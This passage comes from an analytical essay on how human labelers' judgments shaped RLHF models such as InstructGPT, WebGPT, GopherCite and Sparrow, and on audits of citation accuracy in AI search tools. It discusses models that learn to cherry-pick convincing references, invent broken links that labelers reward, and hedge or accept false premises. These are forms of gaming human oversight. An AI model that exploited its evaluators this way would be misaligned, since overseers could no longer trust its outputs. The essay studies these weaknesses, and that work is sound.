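That majority would be right 92% of the time, so a fourth judge who is right 83% of the time should agree with it about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues tested this on the training comparisons that enough labelers had shared. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

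The model of agreement also fits the data on pairs of summaries from the 1.3B language model. Two labelers agreed on 68.6% of these pairs, and from that rate the model predicts that a labeler will agree with the majority of three labelers 74% of the time. The observed rate, for groups of at least three, was 74.4 ± 2.0%. The researchers agreed with the majority of such groups 84.4 ± 3.3% of the time, and with a single labeler 77.7% of the time.

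These gains from voting show that labelers leaned toward the same answer on many disputed comparisons, and that a good share of the disagreement came from individual lapses that other people's judgments could correct. Labelers would also agree 72% of the time if 44% of comparisons were obvious to everyone and they answered the other 56% at random, but then voting would not help, because the majority of three random answers is still random.

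The agreement rates on the 1.3B pairs fit the model less well. If researchers have one level of accuracy and labelers another, researcher–labeler agreement should fall between agreement among researchers and agreement among labelers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labelers agreed with each other 69% of the time, so a researcher and a labeler should have agreed about 71% of the time. They agreed 78% of the time, more than two standard errors above the prediction. The difference could be due to chance, or the comparisons done by both a researcher and a labeler may have been easier than those done by two researchers. Either way, it is another reason to prefer 73% to the headline 77% as a description of how well the labelers reproduced the researchers' judgments.

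Under the model, Anthropic's 63% agreement rate between researchers and labelers could reflect different levels of accuracy. If both groups were equally accurate, each would be right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the labelers would be right only 66% of the time. Neither estimate means much if there was often no right answer because two people wanted different things from an assistant.

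Although voting improved the labels, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. They found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so tripling the number of comparisons would raise it by a little under two points. They did not test whether collecting three labels each for a third as many comparisons would have been better. For random mistakes, the choice is mainly about cost, since the reward model averages over them during training much as a vote does.

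### Errors that everyone shares

The equation for a has a second solution, 0.17, because judges who are right 17% of the time agree with each other as often as judges who are right 83% of the time. It is implausible that labelers were wrong about most summaries, but they could have made the same mistakes about some kinds of summary without changing the agreement rate.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, 20 have a worse output containing a plausible falsehood that misleads most readers. Each judge picks the worse output 83% of the time on those 20 and the better output 83% of the time on the other 80. Two judges agree on 72% of all 100 comparisons, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth judge 78% of the time, just as they would if each judge picked the better output 83% of the time on all 100. But a single judge's accuracy falls from 83% to 70%.

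Voting now raises the share of correct choices from 83% to 92% on the 80 ordinary comparisons, but it raises the share of wrong choices by the same amount on the 20 misleading ones. Voting recovers the answer that most people like these judges would give, so adding more voters would bring overall accuracy up toward 80% and no further, even as every measure of agreement continued to improve. The vote that Stiennon and colleagues tried fits this account as well as it fits one in which all mistakes are independent.

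Including researchers among the judges helps only if the falsehood does not mislead them too.

A rule that requires no reading can also agree with labelers fairly often. Stiennon and colleagues calculated how often labelers' choices matched several mechanical measures, including which summary was longer. On pairs of news summaries, always picking the longer one matched a labeler's choice 62.4 ± 1.4% of the time. Another labeler, who had read the article, matched it 66.9 ± 4.3% of the time, a difference of about one standard error.

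This shows that a good part of the agreement between two people can come from a single feature that both of them like. If both overvalue that feature, comparing their choices will not reveal the bias. The result does not prove that the labelers were lazy, because a longer summary of a news article usually covers more of it and may be better. On Reddit pairs from the 1.3B model, where summaries had a length limit, labelers chose the longer one only 54.4% of the time.

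The policies learned to write longer summaries because labelers preferred them. Length accounted for about a third of the difference in labelers' preferences between the 6.7B policy and a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues treated length as an arbitrary trade-off between brevity and coverage, and could adjust for it because it is easy to measure. A shared bias toward confident wording or precise-looking figures would be much harder to remove from the results.

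### Would other people have chosen the same outputs?

To check whether InstructGPT satisfied only the people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers who produced no training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was made from, at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This answers part of the worry Ziegler and colleagues raised in 2019 about using the same people to train and evaluate a model.

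The new labelers, however, came from the same two suppliers as the original ones and did the same job. The result makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but the model may still have learned to exploit habits of judgment common among freelancers, or among people generally.

Held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for training labelers, a gap too large to be chance if the published margins of error are right. The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons. They worked only on evaluation, which put the outputs of weak and strong models side by side, while most training comparisons involved outputs from models that had learned from human-written examples. Changes to the training labelers' instructions during the project may also have contributed to the gap. Ouyang and colleagues did not break the rates down by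 type of comparison, so neither explanation can be checked.

They ran a second test on the reward model. They divided the training labelers into five groups, each with about the same amount of data, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers from the unseen group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time and those of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time. (In an appendix the team appears to have swapped the two numbers, since a reward model ought to do better on the people who trained it.)

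The reward model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing was about seven-eighths as high for labelers it hadn't been trained on as for those it had. Most of what it learned was therefore common to the labelers, and a small part was specific to individuals. This is reassuring because usually only one labeler judged each comparison. But all five groups of labelers had the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room, so any error the researchers had passed on to everyone would also carry over to new labelers.

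On four sets of summaries, the summarization team's larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other.

| Pairs of summaries from | Two labelers | A labeler and a majority of other labelers | A labeler and the 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on human-written summaries | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on human-written summaries | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 73.1 ± 2.9% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |
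| Final 6.7B policy | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 66.0 ± 7.6% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% | 66.5 ± 1.3% |

On the 1.3B pairs, the reward model agreed with the researchers 78.0 ± 3.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as a single labeler. The labels clearly contained a pattern that a model trained only on Reddit posts could learn and apply to new summaries, including news summaries.

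At Anthropic, too, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did on the 320 test comparisons, even though it had learned only from labelers. Bai and colleagues also tried it on comparisons from an earlier project, which tested for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Anthropic's team had provided both the comparisons and the intended answers, so this test also measures closeness to the researchers. The model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75% cited in the paper. These results support the view that, despite the low 63% agreement between labelers and researchers, much of the noise in individual labelers' choices averaged out over tens of thousands of comparisons and left a standard fairly close to the researchers' own.

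The reward model was about as fallible as a single labeler, which is still well short of the best possible score. On the 1.3B pairs, it agreed with individual labelers 71% of the time, while the noise model implies that a reward model that always gave the answer most labelers favor would agree with them about 80% of the time. A labeler's mistake affects only one comparison, and the next labeler may well choose differently. But the reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so when it overrates a kind of summary, it rewards the policy for every summary of that kind.

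## How WebGPT used cited references to help labelers judge facts

Labelers who share a false belief need an outside source to detect it. They could check a summary against the original Reddit post, but a question such as why some words count as swear words comes with no source text. Nakano and colleagues therefore required WebGPT to support its answers with quotes from web pages, and labelers judged the answers against those quotes.

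### From a search to an answer

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that operates a simple text browser. At each step it receives a written summary that includes the question, the part of the page in view and its past actions, and it responds with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting from the page. The model first learned to do this from about 6,000 examples of people answering questions in the same browser.

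When the model quotes something, the browser checks that the words are on the page and stores them with the page's title and domain, so labelers did not have to worry about invented quotations. Browsing ends when the model chooses to stop or reaches a limit on its actions or on the length of its references. The model then writes its answer using the question and the stored passages. Labelers judged the answer using the same passages, and their task did not include looking at pages the model had opened but not quoted.

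The paper prints an answer to a randomly chosen question about why certain words are "bad". WebGPT had collected five passages from three websites, but its answer cited only two, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. It cited one of them for the claim that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. That passage makes the point in nearly the same words, so a labeler could confirm the claim in seconds. The answer's opening claim, that everyone learns not to use certain words in public, had no citation and could pass as common knowledge.

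### What the labelers did with the references

The full procedure for a comparison had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references on which the answer relies.
4. Mark how well the references support each claim and how relevant the claim is to the question.
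5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall, or call them equally good.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues thought asking labelers to research whether a claim was true would be too difficult and subjective. An answer would therefore be marked down for a true but obscure claim without a reference, but not for a false claim backed by a reliable source. When labelers chose between answers overall, the team asked them to use their best judgment but to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it answered the core question.

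For most of the project, labelers had to record every step of this work on only 10% of comparisons. On the other 90%, they could skip everything except the final choice, so the data cannot show how often they checked each claim. Near the end, the team made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory on every comparison. It also dropped the flags for bad questions, which it felt labelers were overusing.

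Only the labelers' final choice went into training, and the team merged "much better" with "better". The reward model received the references along with the answer, so it could in principle learn that labelers disliked unsupported claims. But the training label was the same whether an answer lost because of a fabricated statistic or because it was hard to follow.

The researchers tried training the reward model to also predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy at predicting labelers' overall choices. The extra ratings might still have made it better at detecting unsupported claims.

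### The argument for references and the evidence behind it

Nakano and colleagues gave three reasons for the design. They expected more accurate feedback, because it is much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true, especially if the claim is technical or vague. They expected less noise, because researchers can write a clearer procedure for checking support than for checking truth. They also valued transparency, since anyone can inspect how the model browsed, and users can check the sources themselves.

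Transparency follows from the design and needs no experiment. The other two are predictions about labelers, and the paper offers little evidence for either. The team reported no agreement rate for answers without references, so the nearest comparison is with the summarization and InstructGPT projects. Labelers on those projects had no references and agreed about as often, but their tasks differed too much for this to count against the design. The researchers also did not report testing labelers' accuracy on answers with known errors.

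The finished model's results are only indirect evidence that references helped labelers judge facts. Labelers preferred the model's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and rated the two about equally for factual accuracy. They made these judgments using the same procedure that had produced the training data, so the judgments have the same weaknesses.

WebGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. The researchers credited its improvement partly to Bing, which filters out some poor sources, and partly to their instructions to prefer reliable ones. Because GPT-3 could not look things up, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of search from the benefit of making labelers' work easier.

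New labelers, who saw no references, preferred WebGPT's answers to popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. In the comparison with human demonstrators' answers, labelers preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time.

The researchers trusted this result less, mainly because fact-checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Labelers could also tell the two kinds of answer apart by style, and some Reddit answers contained links that labelers were not allowed to follow, which may have made those answers look worse. People who post on the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum (ELI5), the source of the questions, want original, simple explanations, but the team did not want labelers to reward those qualities. Many posters also get only a few low-effort replies.

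These are good reasons to discount the 69%. The result shows that WebGPT's answers could appeal to people who saw no citations and had not learned the team's detailed criteria. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because by the researchers' own argument these labelers were poorly placed to judge it.

### A claim with a source that is still false

One TruthfulQA question is whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". GPT-3 replied that it had no comment, which TruthfulQA counts as true but uninformative. Nakano and colleagues chose this as an example of a failure and explained that WebGPT sometimes quotes from highly unreliable sources.

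For a quotation to establish a claim, the claim has to follow from the passage, and the source has to be reliable and right on this point. If a website says that thinking hard enough makes wishes come true and WebGPT repeats this, a labeler who only compared the claim with the passage would find a match. The error should become apparent when the labeler rates the source's trustworthiness, but that step was usually optional.

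This claim is unsupported by the team's definition because the reference is not reliable. The definition would have worked here if someone had applied it, but no labeler approved the answer during training. The model produced 64 attempts, and the reward model selected this one. The researchers suspected that WebGPT did badly because such questions were unlike the ELI5 questions in its training data. They suggested training on deliberately tricky questions and paying close attention to how labelers judge sources. They had made many difficult decisions about how to rate trustworthiness, and the model did not seem to have learned much of that nuance.

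DeepMind tested the difference between a supported answer and a true one more directly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. It sends the user's question to Google, reads long extracts from the results, and gives an answer along with a single word-for-word quotation.

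GopherCite's labelers answered two yes-or-no questions about each response, whether it was plausible and whether it was supported. A response was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The instructions added that an answer they knew to be false was not supported. Unlike WebGPT's reward model, GopherCite's learned to predict both these judgments and which response labelers preferred.

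On factual questions that people had typed into Google, labelers found 80% of the best model's answers both plausible and supported, with a margin of about six points. On ELI5 questions the figure was 67%, with a margin of seven. GopherCite could decline to answer when its reward model gave a low score. When it skipped about 30% of the questions, the rates for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

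The team also paired some correct answers from the dataset with mismatched sentences from the relevant Wikipedia article. Labelers accepted 3.5% of the answers when the sentence was random and 19% when it was the article's first, compared with 83.5% when they saw the passage that the dataset's creators had chosen as evidence. These results are better evidence than anything in the WebGPT paper that labelers read the references, but an irrelevant sentence is much easier to reject than a relevant one that falls slightly short of the claim.

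On TruthfulQA, the results came apart. Labelers rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When labelers judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers to guide them, they rated only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also among the supported ones, the share that was supported but not truthful was at least

$$59.3\% - 22.4\% = 36.9\%$$

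That is more than 60% of the supported answers. TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to elicit false answers, so the share would be lower for ordinary questions.

In the best-known of these examples, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. The sources accurately describe an advertisement and a novel, but the answers present the slogan and the plot as facts about the world.

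The labelers' comments suggest that they knew these claims were not literally true, but they marked them as supported anyway, against their instructions. Menick and colleagues blamed their own training materials, which had not covered such cases, and thought that more attention to them could narrow the gap. The labelers knew enough to reject the answer, but they accepted it because they were judging whether a quotation matched it.

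The researchers also identified a problem that better training would not solve. Hardly anyone has written a web page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because many writers have debunked the myth that the answer is 10% and it found one of their pages.

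WebGPT scored 54% for true and informative answers, much higher than GopherCite's 22%. It could search repeatedly and combine several references, which probably helped with questions like these. But the two teams collected their ratings separately, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Six months after GopherCite, DeepMind extended the approach to conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant trained toemulate this approach in dialogue, which could decide whether to search and showed labelers a short extract from one search result. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, labelers judged the reply plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for an untrained version that always searched.

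On GopherCite's ELI5 questions, where Sparrow had to search every time, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%, each with a margin of about seven points. GopherCite had scored 67% on the same questions in its own paper. The eight-point drop is within the margins of error, but these rates also depend on who does the rating and when.

Glaese and colleagues warned that supported replies are not necessarily correct, so some of them fact-checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations using outside sources. They judged about 80% of its replies true or mostly true. The similarity to the 78% figure is a coincidence, because the fact-check ignored Sparrow's evidence and included replies without any. They did not study whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy, but they observed that it often found convincing search results for medical and financial advice, and even for stereotypes, because they had not blocked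 forums.

In their main evaluation, they also had labelers choose among three replies, one from a model that always searched, one from a model that never did, and one from the model under test. They avoided simple pairs because they worried that labelers would favor the reply with evidence, or the one without, before thinking carefully about either. WebGPT's labelers usually saw references for both answers, which kept them from choosing one just because it had citations, but an impressive-looking citation could still sway them.

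### Choosing the convincing quotation

A reference can mislead even if it is genuine, relevant and from a reliable source. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their own method rewards models for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that citing sources would eventually "not be enough" for judging accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick them in this way.

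Nothing in the procedure requires the model to intend this. Imagine that ten studies have tested a supplement and two of them found a benefit. If just 5% of WebGPT's attempts quote only the two favorable studies, the chance that at least one of its 64 attempts does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

A one-sided answer is then almost always available, and whether the reward model selects it depends on what labelers have preferred before. Every claim in the one-sided answer has a reliable reference, so labelers do not mark it down for unsupported information, their most important criterion. If they tend to find a clear "yes" more useful than an account of mixed results, the reward model selects the one-sided answer. Labelers do not see the eight missing studies, and they have no reason to look for them if they follow the instructions.

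Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They tested this with 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, writing a skeptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Models of all three sizes tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the belief was true. However, they all rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest model did so the most. The wording of the question had no clear effect on how often the models rejected or endorsed the beliefs.

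The team considered the experiment too small for firm conclusions. Even a larger one would not have shown that labelers' preferences caused WebGPT to quote one-sided sources. A search for why the government faked the moon landing will turn up pages by people who think it did, so WebGPT could have quoted such pages even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. A better test would compare the references chosen before and after training on labelers' preferences, or show labelers the evidence that an answer left out and ask them to choose again. The paper reports neither test, so the cherry-picking objection rests mainly on reasoning about the procedure. That reasoning is sound, but it is unknown how much cherry-picking harmed WebGPT's answers.

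OpenAI and DeepMind both hoped to remedy this problem with debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, one model finds evidence for a claim, another finds evidence against it, and a person judges between them. In the supplement example, the second model would be rewarded for producing the eight studies that found no benefit, so labelers would not have to search for the missing evidence themselves.

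Menick and colleagues thought debate could also help with claims that a short quotation cannot establish. For example, the evidence for "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is the absence of a counterexample. In a debate, the claim would stand if the opposing model failed to find one.

Debate still relies on the labeler to decide which side has the stronger argument, and on the opposing model to find the strongest evidence. None of the three teams tried it in these papers. Glaese and colleagues described other groups' early results with single-step versions as mixed. In one experiment, model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another, showing people explanations did not make their answers more accurate.

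### How often citations back the claims now

Today's AI search engines and research tools also cite sources, and auditors have measured how often those sources support the claims. Their results show how much a person would miss by trusting the citations without reading the sources.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit, had people check the citations of four AI search engines. It measured precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, and recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support. Precision averaged 74.5% and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5%. Recall was lower even for engines that did well on it, such as Bing Chat (58.7%) and NeevaAI (67.6%).

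Two audits examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 small claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September and checked whole statements with an automatic classifier.

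Two other papers tested AI agents that search the web and write cited reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used a language model as the judge. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three other models on unsolved questions in biomedicine.

| Audit | What it checked | Share that the source backed |
|---|---|---|
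| *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* | Citations in four AI search engines | 74.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews for trending searches | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews for health questions | 56.7%, after correcting for the classifier's errors |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims in reports by the 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 39–77%, depending on the model |
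| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations of real papers in biomedical answers | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |

The two results for AI Overviews differ by more than 30 points, partly because the auditors counted different things. If a statement contains three claims, and each independently has an 89% chance of being backed, the chance that all three are backed is 0.89³, or about 70%. The health questions were also longer and harder than most trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues compared their classifier with human checkers on 100 statements. The classifier was too strict in 16 of the 19 disagreements, so they adjusted its results upward.

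Whether partial support counts makes a similar difference. *OpenBioRQ*'s rate is 37% or 84% depending on that choice. The share of citations judged to point to the wrong paper also depended on the judge. It was 15.9% with one language model and 10.6% with another.

The figures from Onweller and colleagues may be too low because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Earlier results for research agents were often better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations backed the claim, although the best system scored 65% for citation quality on a harder one.

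No single rate describes all these products, but even the most favorable audit of AI Overviews, by Xu and colleagues, found a problem with one claim in nine. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. One overview in the health audit advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

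Better-supported answers are not necessarily more accurate, either. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Errors by the classifier and by the language model that did the grading could have hidden a weak relationship, but the finding is consistent with GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA. It also matters in practice, because when physicians had listed a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

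Xu and colleagues found that the quality of sources was largely unrelated to whether they backed the claims, so choosing better websites would not by itself fix unsupported claims. *OpenBioRQ*'s survey of agents also found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of research on AI search, reports that in one study 71% to 86% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found that about 16% of the cited sources appeared to be AI-generated, so a labeler who consults a reference may be checking one model's output against another's.

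The amount of searching may matter most for anyone who has to judge such reports. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every level, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the sources were relevant to the claim. A labeler who only checked that each link opened a page on the right subject would have missed almost all of the decline.

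## False or misleading content that labelers missed or rewarded

None of the four teams reported how often labelers preferred a false output to a true one. The evidence, which varies in strength, consists of remarks, printed examples and design choices. In a few places, the researchers said they had seen labelers miss or reward something false. Elsewhere, they noticed a fault in the model and suspected that labelers' choices had helped cause it. Some of their procedures could also have let false statements through, although nobody reported that this happened.

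| Observation | Paper | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot | Nakano and colleagues | Direct admission, no figures |
| Labelers often preferred replies with web links that did not work | Bai and colleagues | Direct admission, no figures |
| Four of seven labelers chose an inaccurate summary | Stiennon and colleagues | Direct observation of one hand-picked case |
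| Labelers who rewarded humility taught the model to hedge | Ouyang and colleagues | The authors' suspicion |
| Labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness during training | Ouyang and colleagues | Design choice, effect unknown |
| Labelers did not have to research whether claims were true | Nakano and colleagues | Design choice, effect unknown |
| Labelers marked down news summaries that contained outside information | Stiennon and colleagues | Direct observation, and the labelers were right |

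### Subtle hallucinations and broken links

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT produced fewer hallucinations (false statements that look plausible at a glance) than GPT-3. They did not test this directly because they had found it "challenging for labelers to spot subtle hallucinations".

The researchers had little reason to exaggerate this problem, since it kept them from reporting a result they would have liked to report. But they gave no figures and did not say how they found the problem or whether the labelers had references. GPT-3 does not supply references, so labelers comparing the two models would have had no passages to check its answers against. The remark therefore doesn't establish that labelers missed hallucinations in WebGPT's training comparisons, where both answers usually had references.

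The WebGPT team cited earlier research in which retrieving documents reduced hallucination, but did not test this directly. The team also pointed out that WebGPT did about as well as human demonstrators on factual accuracy, but that result comes from labelers' ratings. If WebGPT's mistakes were subtler than people's, labelers would have missed more of them and overrated its accuracy. The researchers wrote that its remaining errors of this kind were typically slips in paraphrasing or combining information. A labeler has to read the passage closely to catch such a slip.

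The labelers who compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's did have to check facts, and the team warned them to expect "subtly incorrect or fabricated information". It also told them to count an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the past 10 years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to the question of who is president. This rule was fair to old Reddit posts, but it also excused out-of-date answers from WebGPT. The researchers were also lenient in their own fact-check of answers about conspiracy theories and misconceptions. They called an answer inaccurate only if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims.

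Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told their labelers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. The researchers reported that labelers still "often prefer" replies with web addresses that do not work. They called these addresses probably one of the simplest possible "lies" to debunk, since anyone can try the link.

This is the clearest statement in any of the four papers that labelers rewarded made-up content, but it is a single sentence, and "often" is vague. It also doesn't show that labelers chose these replies because of the links. A reply with a dead link may have been better in every other way, or the other reply may have had a dead link too. The sentence does suggest that labelers didn't test every link, even though they were told to reward honesty.

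The researchers wrote in a footnote that they did not focus explicitly on honesty, because they believed methods other than pure human feedback might be better at teaching it.

RLHF on these labels improved the scores of Anthropic's large models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and it helped more as the models grew. Labelers did not do the scoring, so this is independent evidence that their labels did not make the models less truthful overall, at least by this measure. Bai and colleagues thought that telling labelers to reward honesty "presumably" explained the improvement. But a model that learns to pick the true statement from a list can still invent a web address when it writes freely.

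### What InstructGPT's labelers put first

A labeler can also reward a false statement knowingly. Ouyang and colleagues told the labelers producing InstructGPT's training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that "this is what we really care about".

They said they did not use that order in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out when it should. Risks differ between applications, and a model that learns to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. This reason explains the low priority of harmlessness better than the low priority of truthfulness, because a model can usually correct a false statement without refusing the request.

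If a user asked for a biography of a scientist, one output might be a full page with a single invented prize and another might be three accurate sentences. A labeler who noticed the invented prize could still rank the full page first under the training instructions, but would usually have to rank the three sentences first under the evaluation instructions. The reward model learned only from rankings in which labelers prioritized helpfulness.

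The paper doesn't report how often helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, so the effect on InstructGPT is unknown. The change also supports the main result, because labelers who put truthfulness and harmlessness first still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Even the evaluation instructions contained an exception. Labelers were supposed to rank an output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. That may be what most users want, but it means a slightly less truthful output could rank higher in the final evaluation too.

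Labelers saw only the prompt, so they also had to guess what the user wanted. They marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labelers could guess wrong.

Because some tasks call for invention, a labeler who misunderstands the purpose of a prompt can easily misjudge an invented detail. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is a list of questions and answers in which "Who is Batman?" gets a proper answer and "What is torsalplexity?" gets only a question mark. The writer evidently wanted the model to answer with a question mark when a word means nothing. A labeler who missed the pattern might prefer a confident, made-up definition, though the paper reports no such case.

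### Counting hallucinations on closed-domain tasks

Ouyang and colleagues did count one kind of false content. On closed-domain tasks, where the output should use only information in the prompt, labelers marked whether each output contained made-up information. They marked made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. These percentages combine models of different sizes, which the researchers analyzed separately in an appendix.

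Labelers could check for made-up content in closed-domain tasks because they had the source text, as the summarization labelers did. But these tasks accounted for only 11.8% of the test prompts, and the figures don't measure how often InstructGPT made things up when a customer asked an open question about history or medicine. The researchers acknowledged that this measure and TruthfulQA captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

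Labelers may also have missed some hallucinations on the closed-domain tasks. If they wrongly flagged none, the reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share that labelers caught}$$

If labelers missed the same share of hallucinations from both models, the true rates were higher than reported, but InstructGPT still hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3. If InstructGPT's hallucinations were smoother and harder to notice, its real advantage was smaller. For the advantage to disappear, labelers would have had to catch InstructGPT's hallucinations only 51% (21/41) as often as GPT-3's. Smoother writing alone seems unlikely to cause so large a difference, so InstructGPT probably did hallucinate less, although the exact ratio is uncertain.

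The researchers also used people to judge answers to TruthfulQA, which turned out to matter. In the acknowledgments, they thanked two of that test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated InstructGPT's gains. With human judges, they found improvements over GPT-3 that they called small but significant, except that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its size. (The paper's introduction gives a rosier account, in which InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often.)

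### Why InstructGPT recommended eating socks

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It answered that there was "no clear answer" but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, while others suggest that it fuels the body after a demanding activity. It added that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories and that it is up to each person to decide why eating socks is important to them.

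The researchers suspected that the model gave this answer, which sounds balanced and well informed, because the training data contained few prompts with false premises and the model did not generalize well to them. They did not blame the labelers, who would seldom have had the chance to correct the error if this explanation is right.

The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the labelers' choices had therefore contributed to a separate fault, the hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

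The sock answer also hedges, so both explanations could apply to it. A model that had learned to say there are many theories could give that reply to a question with no sensible answer. But the researchers did not draw that connection, and they tested neither explanation. To test the one about false premises, they could have counted the prompts that contained them and looked at which outputs labelers ranked first. To test the one about hedging, they could have trained a reward model on data from labelers who had no instruction about humility.

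GPT-3 also accepted the premise and told the user that eating socks lets you taste "the essence of enlightenment". Training on labelers' rankings therefore didn't cause the error, though it may have made it sound more respectable. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate a weakness, so the example doesn't show how common such answers were.

The instructions for the final evaluations addressed almost the same problem. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than reply that "It's not totally clear". A labeler who followed this rule would have marked the sock answer down. But the instructions changed during the project, and the paper doesn't say whether labelers had this example when they produced the training data.

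### Coverage, length and accuracy

The wedding post is the only example in the four papers that shows the false statement, the alternative summary and the vote. Four of seven labelers chose the summary that said the woman was unsure whether to try on dresses, although she had never said so. Stiennon and colleagues found the example by looking at comparisons with at least four votes and at least 40% support for each summary, so the vote was bound to be close.

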